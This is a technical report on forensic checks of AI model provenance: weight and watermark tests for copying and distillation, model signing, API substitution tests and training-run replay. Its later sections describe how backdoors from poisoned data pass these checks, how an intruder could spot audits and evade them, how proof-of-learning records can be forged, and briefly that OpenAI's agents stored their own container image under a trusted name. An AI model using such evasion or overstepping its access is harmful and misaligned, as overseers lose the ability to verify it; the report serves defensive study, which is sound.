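The leaked Mistral model appeared online under the name "miqu", and its origin was established when Mistral confirmed it. Zhu and colleagues later compared miqu's weights with those of Meta's published Llama 2-70B and confirmed that miqu derives from that model. That result could not have identified Mistral, since anyone could have started from Llama 2. To identify Mistral, someone would have had to compare miqu with Mistral's private original or read its watermark. It is not publicly known whether the watermark led Mistral to the source of the leak.

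In 2024, a small team released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, as its own work, but unusual private knowledge revealed that it had been copied from MiniCPM, a model from a Chinese group. Zhang and Goldstein recount that testers showed Llama3-V rare ancient Chinese inscriptions and found that, like MiniCPM, it could give the corresponding modern characters. Nobody had planted the inscriptions as a canary, but they worked like one because few other models could have learned to read them. Members of the Llama3-V team apologised and withdrew the model.

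The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE has not ended that way. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) presents evidence that Huawei may have built the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The paper measures how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which relate tokens to each other, and finds strikingly similar profiles in the two models. Huawei denied having built Pangu on another company's model.

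The strength of this evidence depends on how often unrelated models have similar profiles. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, the profile test classified 99.6% of LeaFBench pairs correctly. But Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) studied more than 110 pairs in *Who Built This Model?* and found that the test often failed to distinguish unrelated models from models of different sizes in the same series. Models in a series share a design and a training recipe without sharing weights, so a similar recipe might explain part of a resemblance. Zhang and Goldstein listed the origin of Pangu Pro MoE as unclear in their own comparison of 25 models.

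Cisco describes Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, as partly built on Kimi 2.5. Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had published the weights, so the case is more about disclosure than theft. Cisco mentions it as an example of a complicated supply chain and gives no test result for it. Cisco's kit works only on models with downloadable weights, so it cannot check a model that a company offers only as a service.

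### When the thief keeps the model private

None of these methods works if the thief runs the model only in private, because the owner has no weights or answers to test. Finding no copy among public models is therefore weak evidence against theft, particularly if the likely thief is a spy agency with no reason to release the model.

The evidence may become available later, if an employee leaks the private copy, police seize it or its holder starts selling access. By then the owner may have retired the original model, but would still need its weights, the secret prompts and any watermark key to make the comparison, as well as proof of when each was created.

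## Can an owner show that another model was trained on its outputs or private data?

An owner who watermarked the text, or hid secret random strings in it, can often show that another model was trained on it. Without such preparation, the evidence is much easier to dispute.

Intruders may steal a private dataset, as they did with customers' data at Fireworks, and train a model on it. Or a competitor may collect a model's answers through ordinary accounts and use them for distillation. Neither method gives the suspect the owner's weights, so tests that compare weights do not apply, and the owner has to look for traces of the text instead.

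### The trace that watermarked text leaves

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that training a model on another model's watermarked answers can leave traces of the watermark in the newly trained model. Their main experiments used a watermark added during generation. Before each token, software combines the previous two tokens with a secret key to select a quarter of the vocabulary, the "green list", and makes those tokens somewhat more likely. About 25% of the tokens in ordinary text are green by chance, and watermarked text contains a higher share.

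A model that trains on this text picks up a slight preference for the same tokens after the same pairs of tokens. The preference is usually too faint to notice in the model's own writing. If the owner can run the suspect model's weights, a more sensitive test is available:

1. Feed watermarked text into the suspect model and record the token it considers most likely at each position.
2. Use the secret key to check whether that token is green.
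3. Skip any combination of tokens already scored, and any position whose preceding pair appeared earlier in the same text.
4. Count the green predictions and calculate how often chance would produce at least that many.

If the model never trained on the watermarked text, each prediction has a 25% chance of being green. For *S* green predictions out of *N*, the p-value is

*p* = Σ (from *k* = *S* to *N*) C(*N*, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(*N*−*k*).

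Out of 10,000 predictions, about 2,500 would be green by chance, and 2,700 green predictions would have a p-value of about 2 in a million. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 predictions, enough for a green share of just 25.4% to have a p-value below 1 in 100,000.

Researchers had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 questions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. The share of watermarked text needed to detect this training depended on what the owner could examine and whether the owner had kept the answers it sent to the suspect.

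| Access to the suspect model | Owner kept the answers | Watermarked share of the fine-tuning data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Answers only | Yes | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only | No | About 10% | About 10⁻⁵ |

The tests that used only the model's answers scored 600,000 tokens, which takes roughly 10,000 queries. These shares also refer to a small fine-tuning set of 14 million tokens, so five per cent is 700,000 tokens. Five per cent of a 10-trillion-token pretraining collection would be 500 billion, so the result provides little evidence about watermarked text scattered through pretraining data.

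The test must skip repeats because a model can copy a green token from the text in front of it without having trained on the watermark. For models that had not trained on watermarked text, the answers-only test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ without the extra rules against this copying and 0.42 with them, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) identifies another source of false alarms. The p-value calculation is valid only if the watermark acts on individual tokens. If the owner's software favours whole passages that happen to be green, an innocent model with similar writing habits will also predict green tokens too often.

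Further training weakens the trace. In one test where 10% of the data carried the watermark, a second fine-tuning on human-written text raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. The owner also needs to know roughly what the suspect model was trained on. For a model trained on watermarked English text, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but only between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in other languages.

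Some newer watermarks leave each token's overall probability unchanged and use the secret key to steer the random draw. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models needed many examples to learn low-distortion watermarks well enough to write watermarked text themselves. But an owner checking for distillation needs to find only a faint statistical preference. In *TextSeal* (2026), Sander, Chang and colleagues had a 14-billion-weight model write solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a 3-billion-weight student on about 2,000 of them. All three watermarks they tried left a detectable trace, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini. For their own watermark, TextSeal, the p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. They had access to the student's weights. They also watermarked every solution, so the experiment does not establish how small a watermarked share of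 the training data would still be detectable.

A student model can pick up a mark even without seeing the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student received only the teacher's scores for its work, but the mark still appeared in the form of its answers and in how it solved problems. Continued training weakened the mark but left it detectable, and deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it further.

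These tests can show that a model trained on watermarked text, but not how its developer obtained the text. The developer may have bought it from a reseller or collected it from public web pages where users had posted it. A small trace of the watermark is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate distillation than a large one.

According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Anthropic said that every Claude model released after 2 August 2026 would watermark all its text with a method based on SynthID. Anthropic also plans a public detection service, which it alone will control. An outside expert could not independently check an accusation with that service alone, because the most sensitive tests require the secret key.

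### One planted string among 1,000

A canary in a private dataset can be a sentence that nobody else would write, such as "The locker code is" followed by nine random digits. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used strings like this to measure how much a model had memorised.

Suppose an owner generates 1,000 sentences of this form, plants one at random in the dataset and keeps the other 999 secret. The owner later ranks all 1,000 by the probability a suspect model assigns to them, from highest to lowest. If the model never saw the dataset, the planted sentence is equally likely to hold any rank, because it was chosen at random. If it ranks first, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If it ranks 20th, the p-value is 0.02.

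The owner doesn't need to know anything else about the suspect's training data, because the random choice alone justifies the calculation. As with the secret prompts for testing a copied model, a dated hash can prove that the owner made the choice before the test.

A p-value of 0.001 is useful evidence against one suspected model, but it is too weak for a search through many models. If the owner plants a second canary, chosen from its own set of 1,000, the chance that both rank first in an unrelated model is one in a million.

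Getting the model to remember the string is harder. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted invented sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Existing tests could not detect medium-length sequences even after 100 repetitions. With longer sequences and many more repetitions, a planted sequence outscored an unused one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers routinely remove duplicates from their data, so a thief could delete heavily repeated canaries without looking for them. A poor rank is therefore weak evidence that the suspect didn't use the data.

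### Private text without a mark

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on. Other methods compare the result with that of models trained without the text. Sander and colleagues found that this kind of test could also give a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ when a model was trained on another model's answers, but only if the owner had the suspect model's weights and knew exactly which answers were used to train it.

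A single document usually gives only a weak signal of whether a model was trained on it, so dataset inference combines the signals from many. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues compared texts a model might have trained on with similar texts it could not have seen. They used part of each group to learn which measures best separated the two, then tested the rest for a difference. On models trained on the Pile, a public collection, they distinguished training data from held-out data with p-values below 0.1 and no false positives. However, that threshold is lenient for accusing someone of theft.

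Critics argue that many apparent successes of membership inference came from detecting differences between the compared texts, not memorisation. One widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles about events from 2023 onwards, many of which anyone can tell apart by looking for dates. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Debeshee Das and colleagues, 2024) used similar sorting, without consulting the model, and outperformed published attacks on the same benchmarks. Earlier that year, Michael Duan and colleagues had found that most attacks barely did better than guessing when the compared texts came from the same source and period.

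The same mistake could easily happen after a theft. If a company compares its stolen 2025 customer records with new records from 2026, a model trained in late 2025 may predict the 2025 records better even if it was never trained on them, because its training data covers more of that year's products and events.

Maini and colleagues propose using comparison texts from the same distribution, such as an author's unpublished drafts. But drafts differ from finished work, and the owner chose which to publish. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Jie Zhang and colleagues argue that such comparisons cannot establish a reliable false alarm rate. They accept tests based on randomly chosen canaries, because the owner knows exactly how a model that wasn't trained on the data would behave. They also accept word-for-word recovery of long passages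 that such a model would be very unlikely to produce.

Random choice can also make dataset inference more reliable. Suppose an owner writes two versions of 1,000 records and tosses a coin to choose which version of each to include in the dataset. A model that wasn't trained on the dataset should fit the included version better in about 500 pairs. If a suspect model does so in 560, the p-value is below 1 in 10,000, even though the signal from any one pair is negligible. As with canaries, the owner has to do this before the theft and keep the unused versions safe.

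### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published about distillation

The companies' public accusations rest mostly on account activity, not on tests of the suspected models. OpenAI has raised the issue since early 2025. In a February 2026 memo to US lawmakers, it accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). It also linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees.

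Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Individual requests could look ordinary, but variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic says request metadata led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

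Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) extended the accusations to seven companies and gave much larger numbers.

| Accused company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
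| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It described the kinds of evidence it used but published neither the account records nor a test of those models, so outsiders cannot check the evidence or the conclusion. The announced watermark would not help with these campaigns because they took place before August.

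Account monitoring can also miss the company that eventually uses the text. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, which got them from ordinary users of intermediary services. A watermark test on SenseTime's models could in principle detect training on such text, regardless of who first requested it.

Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This complicates black-box tests, because anyone who tested such a service might find Claude's watermark or habits in its answers simply because Claude wrote them. Testing downloaded weights avoids this problem.

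OpenAI disclosed another campaign on 30 September. It had noticed low-level activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July that fitted a pattern of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to say more "for security reasons".

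The accused companies have said little in reply. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic later accused Alibaba in a letter, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by 25 June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry called similar US government allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Its defence of the technique does not address the alleged fake accounts. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers have also objected to the lack of evidence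 for US claims about that model.

Even complete account records would show who requested the answers but not whether a model was trained on them. A developer could make a stronger case by adding a watermark test, which would be more sensitive if the developer had saved the answers it sent to suspicious accounts. Sander and colleagues tried this with access to the suspect model's weights, when 5% of its fine-tuning data was watermarked. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵ even when only 0.1% of the saved texts were in the training data, and below 10⁻³⁰ when 10% were.

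## Is the model in service the one that was trained and approved?

A developer that signed a list of the model files' hashes at release can confirm months later that a stored model is the one it approved. This check cannot show whether the approved model was sound. Customers who use a model through an interface have no files to hash, so they must compare its answers with those of a reference copy. These comparisons reveal many substitutions but miss small, targeted changes.

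### Checking the files against a signed list

A released model consists of many files, including the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A change to any of them can alter the model's behaviour. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers all the files with one signature. The developer lists each file with its hash and signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

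Months later, an investigator would:

1. Hash every stored file. At a gigabyte per second, the 758 gigabytes of the largest K2-Horizon model would take about 13 minutes.
2. Compare the results with the signed list, and treat a missing or extra file as a mismatch too.
3. Check the signature on the list.
4. Confirm that the signer had authority to release the model, that the signature dates from the release, and that the list belongs to the version that should be in service.

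The fourth step depends on how the developer signed the model. OMS supports ordinary keys, company certificates and Sigstore, a set of free signing services. An ordinary key provides no independent evidence of when a signature was made, so someone who stole the key could backdate a signature.

Sigstore replaces long-lived signing keys with temporary ones. The signer creates a key and logs in with an existing identity, such as an email address or an automated workflow. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity and lasts about ten minutes. The signer signs the files and discards the key. A trusted timestamp or an entry in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, shows that the files were signed while the certificate was valid. Rekor uses a Merkle tree, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. Google (2025) points out that anyone can audit the log for signatures on malicious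 files, and a developer can search it for signatures in its own name that it does not recognise.

The dates on signatures have not always been reliable. *No, not RSA-2048*, from the security company Chainguard, describes a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen login token keep producing valid signatures after the certificate had expired. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Anyone checking an old signature should use the corrected software.

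| What happened | Hashes | Signature | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder swapped a file after release | Do not match the approved list | Still valid on the approved list | A backup of the original file |
| A failing disk corrupted a file | Do not match the approved list | Still valid on the approved list | A backup of the original file |
| Someone altered the model before signing | Match | Valid | Training records, or tests of the model itself |
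| A thief signed an altered model with a stolen key | Match the thief's list but not the approved one | Valid on both lists | The developer's release records; an unfamiliar entry in the public log, if the thief's signature is there |
| An intruder put back an older approved model | Match the older list but not the current one | Valid on both lists | The developer's release records |

A mismatch alone does not show whether the change was an attack or an accident. Comparing the file with a good backup may help, because a failing disk usually damages a few blocks, while fine-tuning changes weights throughout the file.

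A model can also match its signed version and still contain a backdoor. Suppose an attacker creates a backdoor by planting 250 poisoned documents in the training data in January, and the developer signs the finished model in April. In October, investigators find that every hash matches and the signature is valid. This tells them that nobody changed the stored files after the signing, so they can concentrate on the months before April. But the checks can't reveal the backdoor, because it was already in the weights when the developer signed them. In its case for signing models, Google assumes that nobody had compromised the training infrastructure.

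### Recording how the model was made

Build provenance covers part of the period before signing. It is a signed statement of how a program was produced, usually naming the source code, its exact version and the automated process that built it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for such statements. For a model, the statement would describe the training run instead of a build, and could list the hashes of the training code, the dataset, the starting checkpoint and the finished weights. If someone trained a poisoned model elsewhere and put it in the release folder before signing, that model would have no matching statement.

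Investigators used missing provenance as a clue in December 2024, after attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. According to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) by PyPI, the registry that distributed the package, provenance and Sigstore's logs showed that the first malicious versions had come through the project's own release process. That narrowed the search to the source code and the build. The second group had no provenance because the attackers had uploaded it directly with an old access token.

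In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a maker of web development tools. SLSA (2026) explains that the packages carried valid provenance naming the right source code and release process, because the attackers' code was running inside that process. The provenance met SLSA's Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing credentials. SLSA says these additional requirements would have prevented the attack.

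The run records held the better clue, since both runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have exposed the attack within minutes. An AI developer could look for a similar sign, such as an approved checkpoint that came from a failed or cancelled job.

Even Level 3 provenance would not expose poisoned data, because the statement would correctly give the hash of the poisoned dataset.

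### Who signs models in 2026

Some large companies sign the models they publish, but the practice is still developing. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC Catalog with OMS, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, on what it describes as a prototype for signing models automatically during upload.

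Provenance is better established for ordinary software, though what it records varies. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that npm, the main JavaScript registry, has generated build provenance by default since July 2025 for eligible projects that use its newer publishing method. The usual tool for publishing to PyPI, where AI developers get much of their software, records who uploaded a file instead of how it was built. Even pip, the standard Python installer, has only this weaker record. An investigator checking an old training pipeline may therefore find good evidence for some packages and little for others.

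### When there is no matching file to check

Developers often compress a model before serving it. If the K2-Horizon team stored each number in one byte instead of two, the largest model would shrink from 758 to 379 gigabytes and the hashes of its weights files would change. A legitimate copy would then fail a check against the original list of hashes. The developer can prevent this by also signing the compressed files, with a record that links them to the approved originals. Without that record, investigators can compress the approved weights again and compare hashes, but they need the same software and settings, and a process that gives identical results each time.

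A correct file on disk does not prove that the servers are using it. An intruder could send requests to another model or replace the software around the weights. OpenAI's agents stored their own container image under a trusted name, and a check of the weights alone would have missed that.

Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs individual answers to show which model version produced them. Customers therefore have to judge the model by its answers.

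### Comparing samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this question. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. A language model's answers vary, so the tester checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain.

To measure the similarity of two answers, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

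*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*,

where *A* is the average similarity between two reference answers to the same prompt, *B* is the average between two answers from the service, and *C* is the average between one answer from each. Suppose *A* and *B* are both 12 matching positions out of 50. If the models are the same, *C* should also be about 12, and *D* is about zero. If *C* is only 9, *D* is 6.

To find out how large *D* could become by chance, the tester can pool the answers, then repeatedly divide them at random and recalculate *D*. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value as large as the original, the tester flags the service. This sets the false alarm rate at about 5%.

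A test's power is the share of real differences it detects. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of five models. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

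Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services, from nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. At the 1% false alarm rate they had set, they would expect less than one false alarm across all 31 services. All four of Perplexity's services failed. In one example, three answers from Perplexity gave the same publisher and year for a book, while answers from Meta's weights varied. This suggests Perplexity's version was less random, but its settings could cause that, so it is not evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

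A customer who saved 250 of a service's answers when they approved it could also compare them with new answers months later to test whether the service had changed. This doesn't require access to the weights.

### Newer tests

A provider might send only some requests to a different model, and an intruder could do the same with an altered one. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for such mixtures. The tester runs each answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates

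*z* = (*s* − *h*) / √*v*,

where *s* is how improbable the model finds the answer's tokens, *h* is the value expected if the model had written them, and *v* is the variance. The tester first adjusts for the service's temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. The test then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

Honest providers use different settings, which can cause false alarms. Across 26 services that appeared to be honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%, and most were far lower. With 200 requests, the test detected another model answering 10% of them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. But it rarely detected an earlier release of the same Qwen model served on the developer's own platform with long answers. Even when that release answered a quarter of the requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time.

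Mei and colleagues also adapted Gao's test and a method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks how each answer ranks among about 100 answers from a local copy. After they calibrated both tests for the same range of honest settings, neither detected any of the 10% mixtures. Both tests compete with Mei and colleagues' own method, but the result shows that allowing for ordinary differences between providers can greatly reduce a test's power.

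*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler questions. It asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compares the model's preferences with stored answers from a trusted service. With 50 answers to each of five questions, this test reliably detected most of the 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. However, changing a service's settings could make an unaltered model fail the test.

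| Test | Requests per audit | Cost of requests | Designed to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200–250 | Less than $1 | Any broad change in the answers |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | Less than $0.16 | A different model answering some requests |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | $0.003–0.048 | A different model answering all requests |

Identifying a model is easier than showing that nobody has altered it. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked models for 294 whole numbers and identified the right model out of 51 in 92.7% of cases. Their method always chooses one of the known models, so it would probably identify a slightly altered copy as the original.

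### Changes these tests would miss

If none of the test prompts contains a backdoor's trigger and the backdoor has no side effects, the backdoored model's answers come from the same distribution as the clean model's. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would then flag the backdoored model 5% of the time, and collecting more answers to those prompts would not help.

Rare topics cause a similar problem. Suppose an altered model gives slanted answers about one company, which comes up in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts. The chance that a random set of prompts includes that company is about 0.25% for 25 prompts and about 2% for 200. Even if it did, one slanted answer would not be enough for Mei and colleagues' test, which flagged a service only when more than five to eight of 200 answers were unusual, depending on the model and the length of the answers. A fluent but slanted answer might not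 count as unusual.

Careless tampering may have side effects that are easier to find. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code. After only 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. But they did not test backdoors, and a careful attacker could train the altered model to match the original on ordinary prompts.

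An intruder who controls the servers could recognise a test and answer it with the approved model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this among the ways a dishonest provider could avoid detection. If the intruder altered answers for only a few chosen customers, tests run by anyone else would also miss the change.

A developer can check its own service more precisely. *DiFR* (2025) points out that Gao's test and the rank-based test compare overall distributions and do not use the random seed behind each answer. A developer that logged its prompts, answers and seeds can recompute past answers with the approved weights, as Rinberg and colleagues proposed for detecting theft. Checking all traffic would cover the rare conversations in which someone used the trigger, and could reveal a swapped model that ordinary test prompts had missed. But the check would pass if the approved model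 already contained the backdoor, because recomputing those conversations would give the same backdoored answers.

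## Can a finished training run and its data be checked against the record?

A developer that kept the right records can rerun part of an old training run and check whether it arrives at the same weights. A match shows that the recorded code and data could have produced those weights, but a model poisoned through its recorded training data would also pass. Investigators have to look for poisoned examples separately, which is much easier when they have a known bad output to trace backwards.

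### How to replay part of a training run

Replay means repeating training from one saved checkpoint and comparing the result with the next one. Suppose the K2-Horizon team suspected that someone had interfered with its largest model between steps 200,000 and 205,000. An investigator would:

1. Load the checkpoint from step 200,000.
2. Set up a trusted copy of the training code with the original settings and random seeds.
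3. Train for 5,000 steps on the same data in the same order.
4. Compare the new weights with the checkpoint from step 205,000.

The checkpoint has to contain more than weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the optimiser's running averages of past updates, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data. If any of these is missing, even an honest rerun can diverge from the original run.

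Replaying a segment takes about as much computation as training it did. The largest K2-Horizon model's pretraining has 90 segments of 5,000 steps, so replaying one would take about 1.1% of the run's computation.

The code and data for the replay must come from trusted copies. If someone had tampered with the training code, as an intern allegedly did at ByteDance, rerunning that code would reproduce the altered weights. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) similarly argues that in reinforcement learning, an intact log that replays exactly shows that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

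### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

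Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a graphics processor may split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Chips also differ in how they round a combined multiplication and addition, and in whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same seed can produce different random numbers on different hardware, and changing the number of machines can change the order of the training data.

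Each difference is tiny, but later steps build on it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained an image-recognition network for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two networks trained from different starting weights. Repeating the whole run gave an error of 95.5% of that distance, so the copy was almost as far from the original as a separately trained network would be. Software settings that reduce randomness cut this error to 57%, but they did not help with a larger network.

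Investigators therefore replay short segments and start each one from a saved checkpoint, so that rounding differences have little time to grow.

### How a tolerance leaves room for tampering

Jia and colleagues used this approach in a scheme they called proof-of-learning. They wanted a developer to be able to prove that it had trained a model, either in an ownership dispute or when another company had paid for the training. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints and records the settings, the data order and hashes of the data. A verifier later replays selected segments and accepts each one if

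*d*(*W*′, *W*) ≤ *δ*,

where *W* is the recorded set of weights, *W*′ is the replayed set, *d* is the distance between them and *δ* is the tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than honest rounding differences but much smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

To save computation, the verifier replays only the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues chose these segments because they expected a forged record to contain large jumps.

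Forgers could exploit both the tolerance and the selection rule. Rui Zhang and colleagues showed that they could forge a record with less computation than honest training if every false step stayed within the tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this forgery relied on loose settings. On one dataset, it failed when they cut both the tolerance and the number of steps between checkpoints to a tenth.

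They then developed forgeries that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the resources. A forger who knew the verifier would check only the largest changes could make those changes honestly and fake the rest. A tolerance that varied with the size of each change stopped all known attacks in their tests, but they could not prove it would stop new ones.

When a developer investigates its own model, the possible forger is an intruder, who doesn't need to invent a whole training run and could instead make a small change in each segment. Each replay starts from the recorded checkpoint, which already includes the earlier changes. If an intruder pushed the weights in the same direction by just under the tolerance in each of 90 segments, every segment would pass, but the pushes would add up to nearly 90 times the tolerance.

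### Testing whether a model trained on the recorded data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper check that investigators can apply to every segment. It uses the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they calculate

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*.

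Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a high *M* suggests that the model has memorized *d*. If the record is accurate, *M* jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d* and then gradually falls, a pattern that invented checkpoints lack.

The researchers tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. Testing 1% of the texts in each segment would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. In their GPT-2 experiments, this kind of test revealed invented checkpoints and records that combined two runs. It could also flag segments where the trainer had secretly skipped some of the declared data.

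They also suggest tying the record to one dataset. Before training, the developer hashes every item and calculates the random seed from the hashes. The seed determines the starting weights and the data order. If someone later changed one character in one document, the seed would give a completely different order, which would not match the memorization measured in the checkpoints. A developer has to set this up before training, but investigators can apply the memory test to any old run with suitable checkpoints and a known data order.

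The memory test cannot reveal secretly added data, because the investigator doesn't know which text to test. Large additions, however, can change the weights by a suspicious amount. This happened when Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code, about 25 million tokens, to a segment of web text, and replay confirmed the difference. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect such small additions.

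Their full protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, an important part of how developers now train their models, because the training data do not exist until the model generates them.

### Making training exactly repeatable

If an honest replay always matched the original run exactly, investigators would not need to allow for small differences, and even one undeclared document could change the result. Two projects from 2026 achieved exact replay, with very different overheads.

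Xia and colleagues made fine-tuning repeatable on matching hardware and software. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The company doing the training records a hash at every step and seals the record before the auditor chooses which steps to check. The researchers replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly.

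For a 7-billion-weight model, this made training 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the delay came from forcing the processor to calculate in a fixed order. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1%.

In a 100-step test, the researchers planted two false log entries and skipped one update. The auditor drew ten random steps, caught one of the false entries and stopped there. Separate checks aimed at the other two changes caught both. Training took 363 seconds. The random audit took 145 seconds, even though it stopped early. Checking a step can require replaying several steps before it, so checking ten of the 100 steps can take much more than 10% of the training time.

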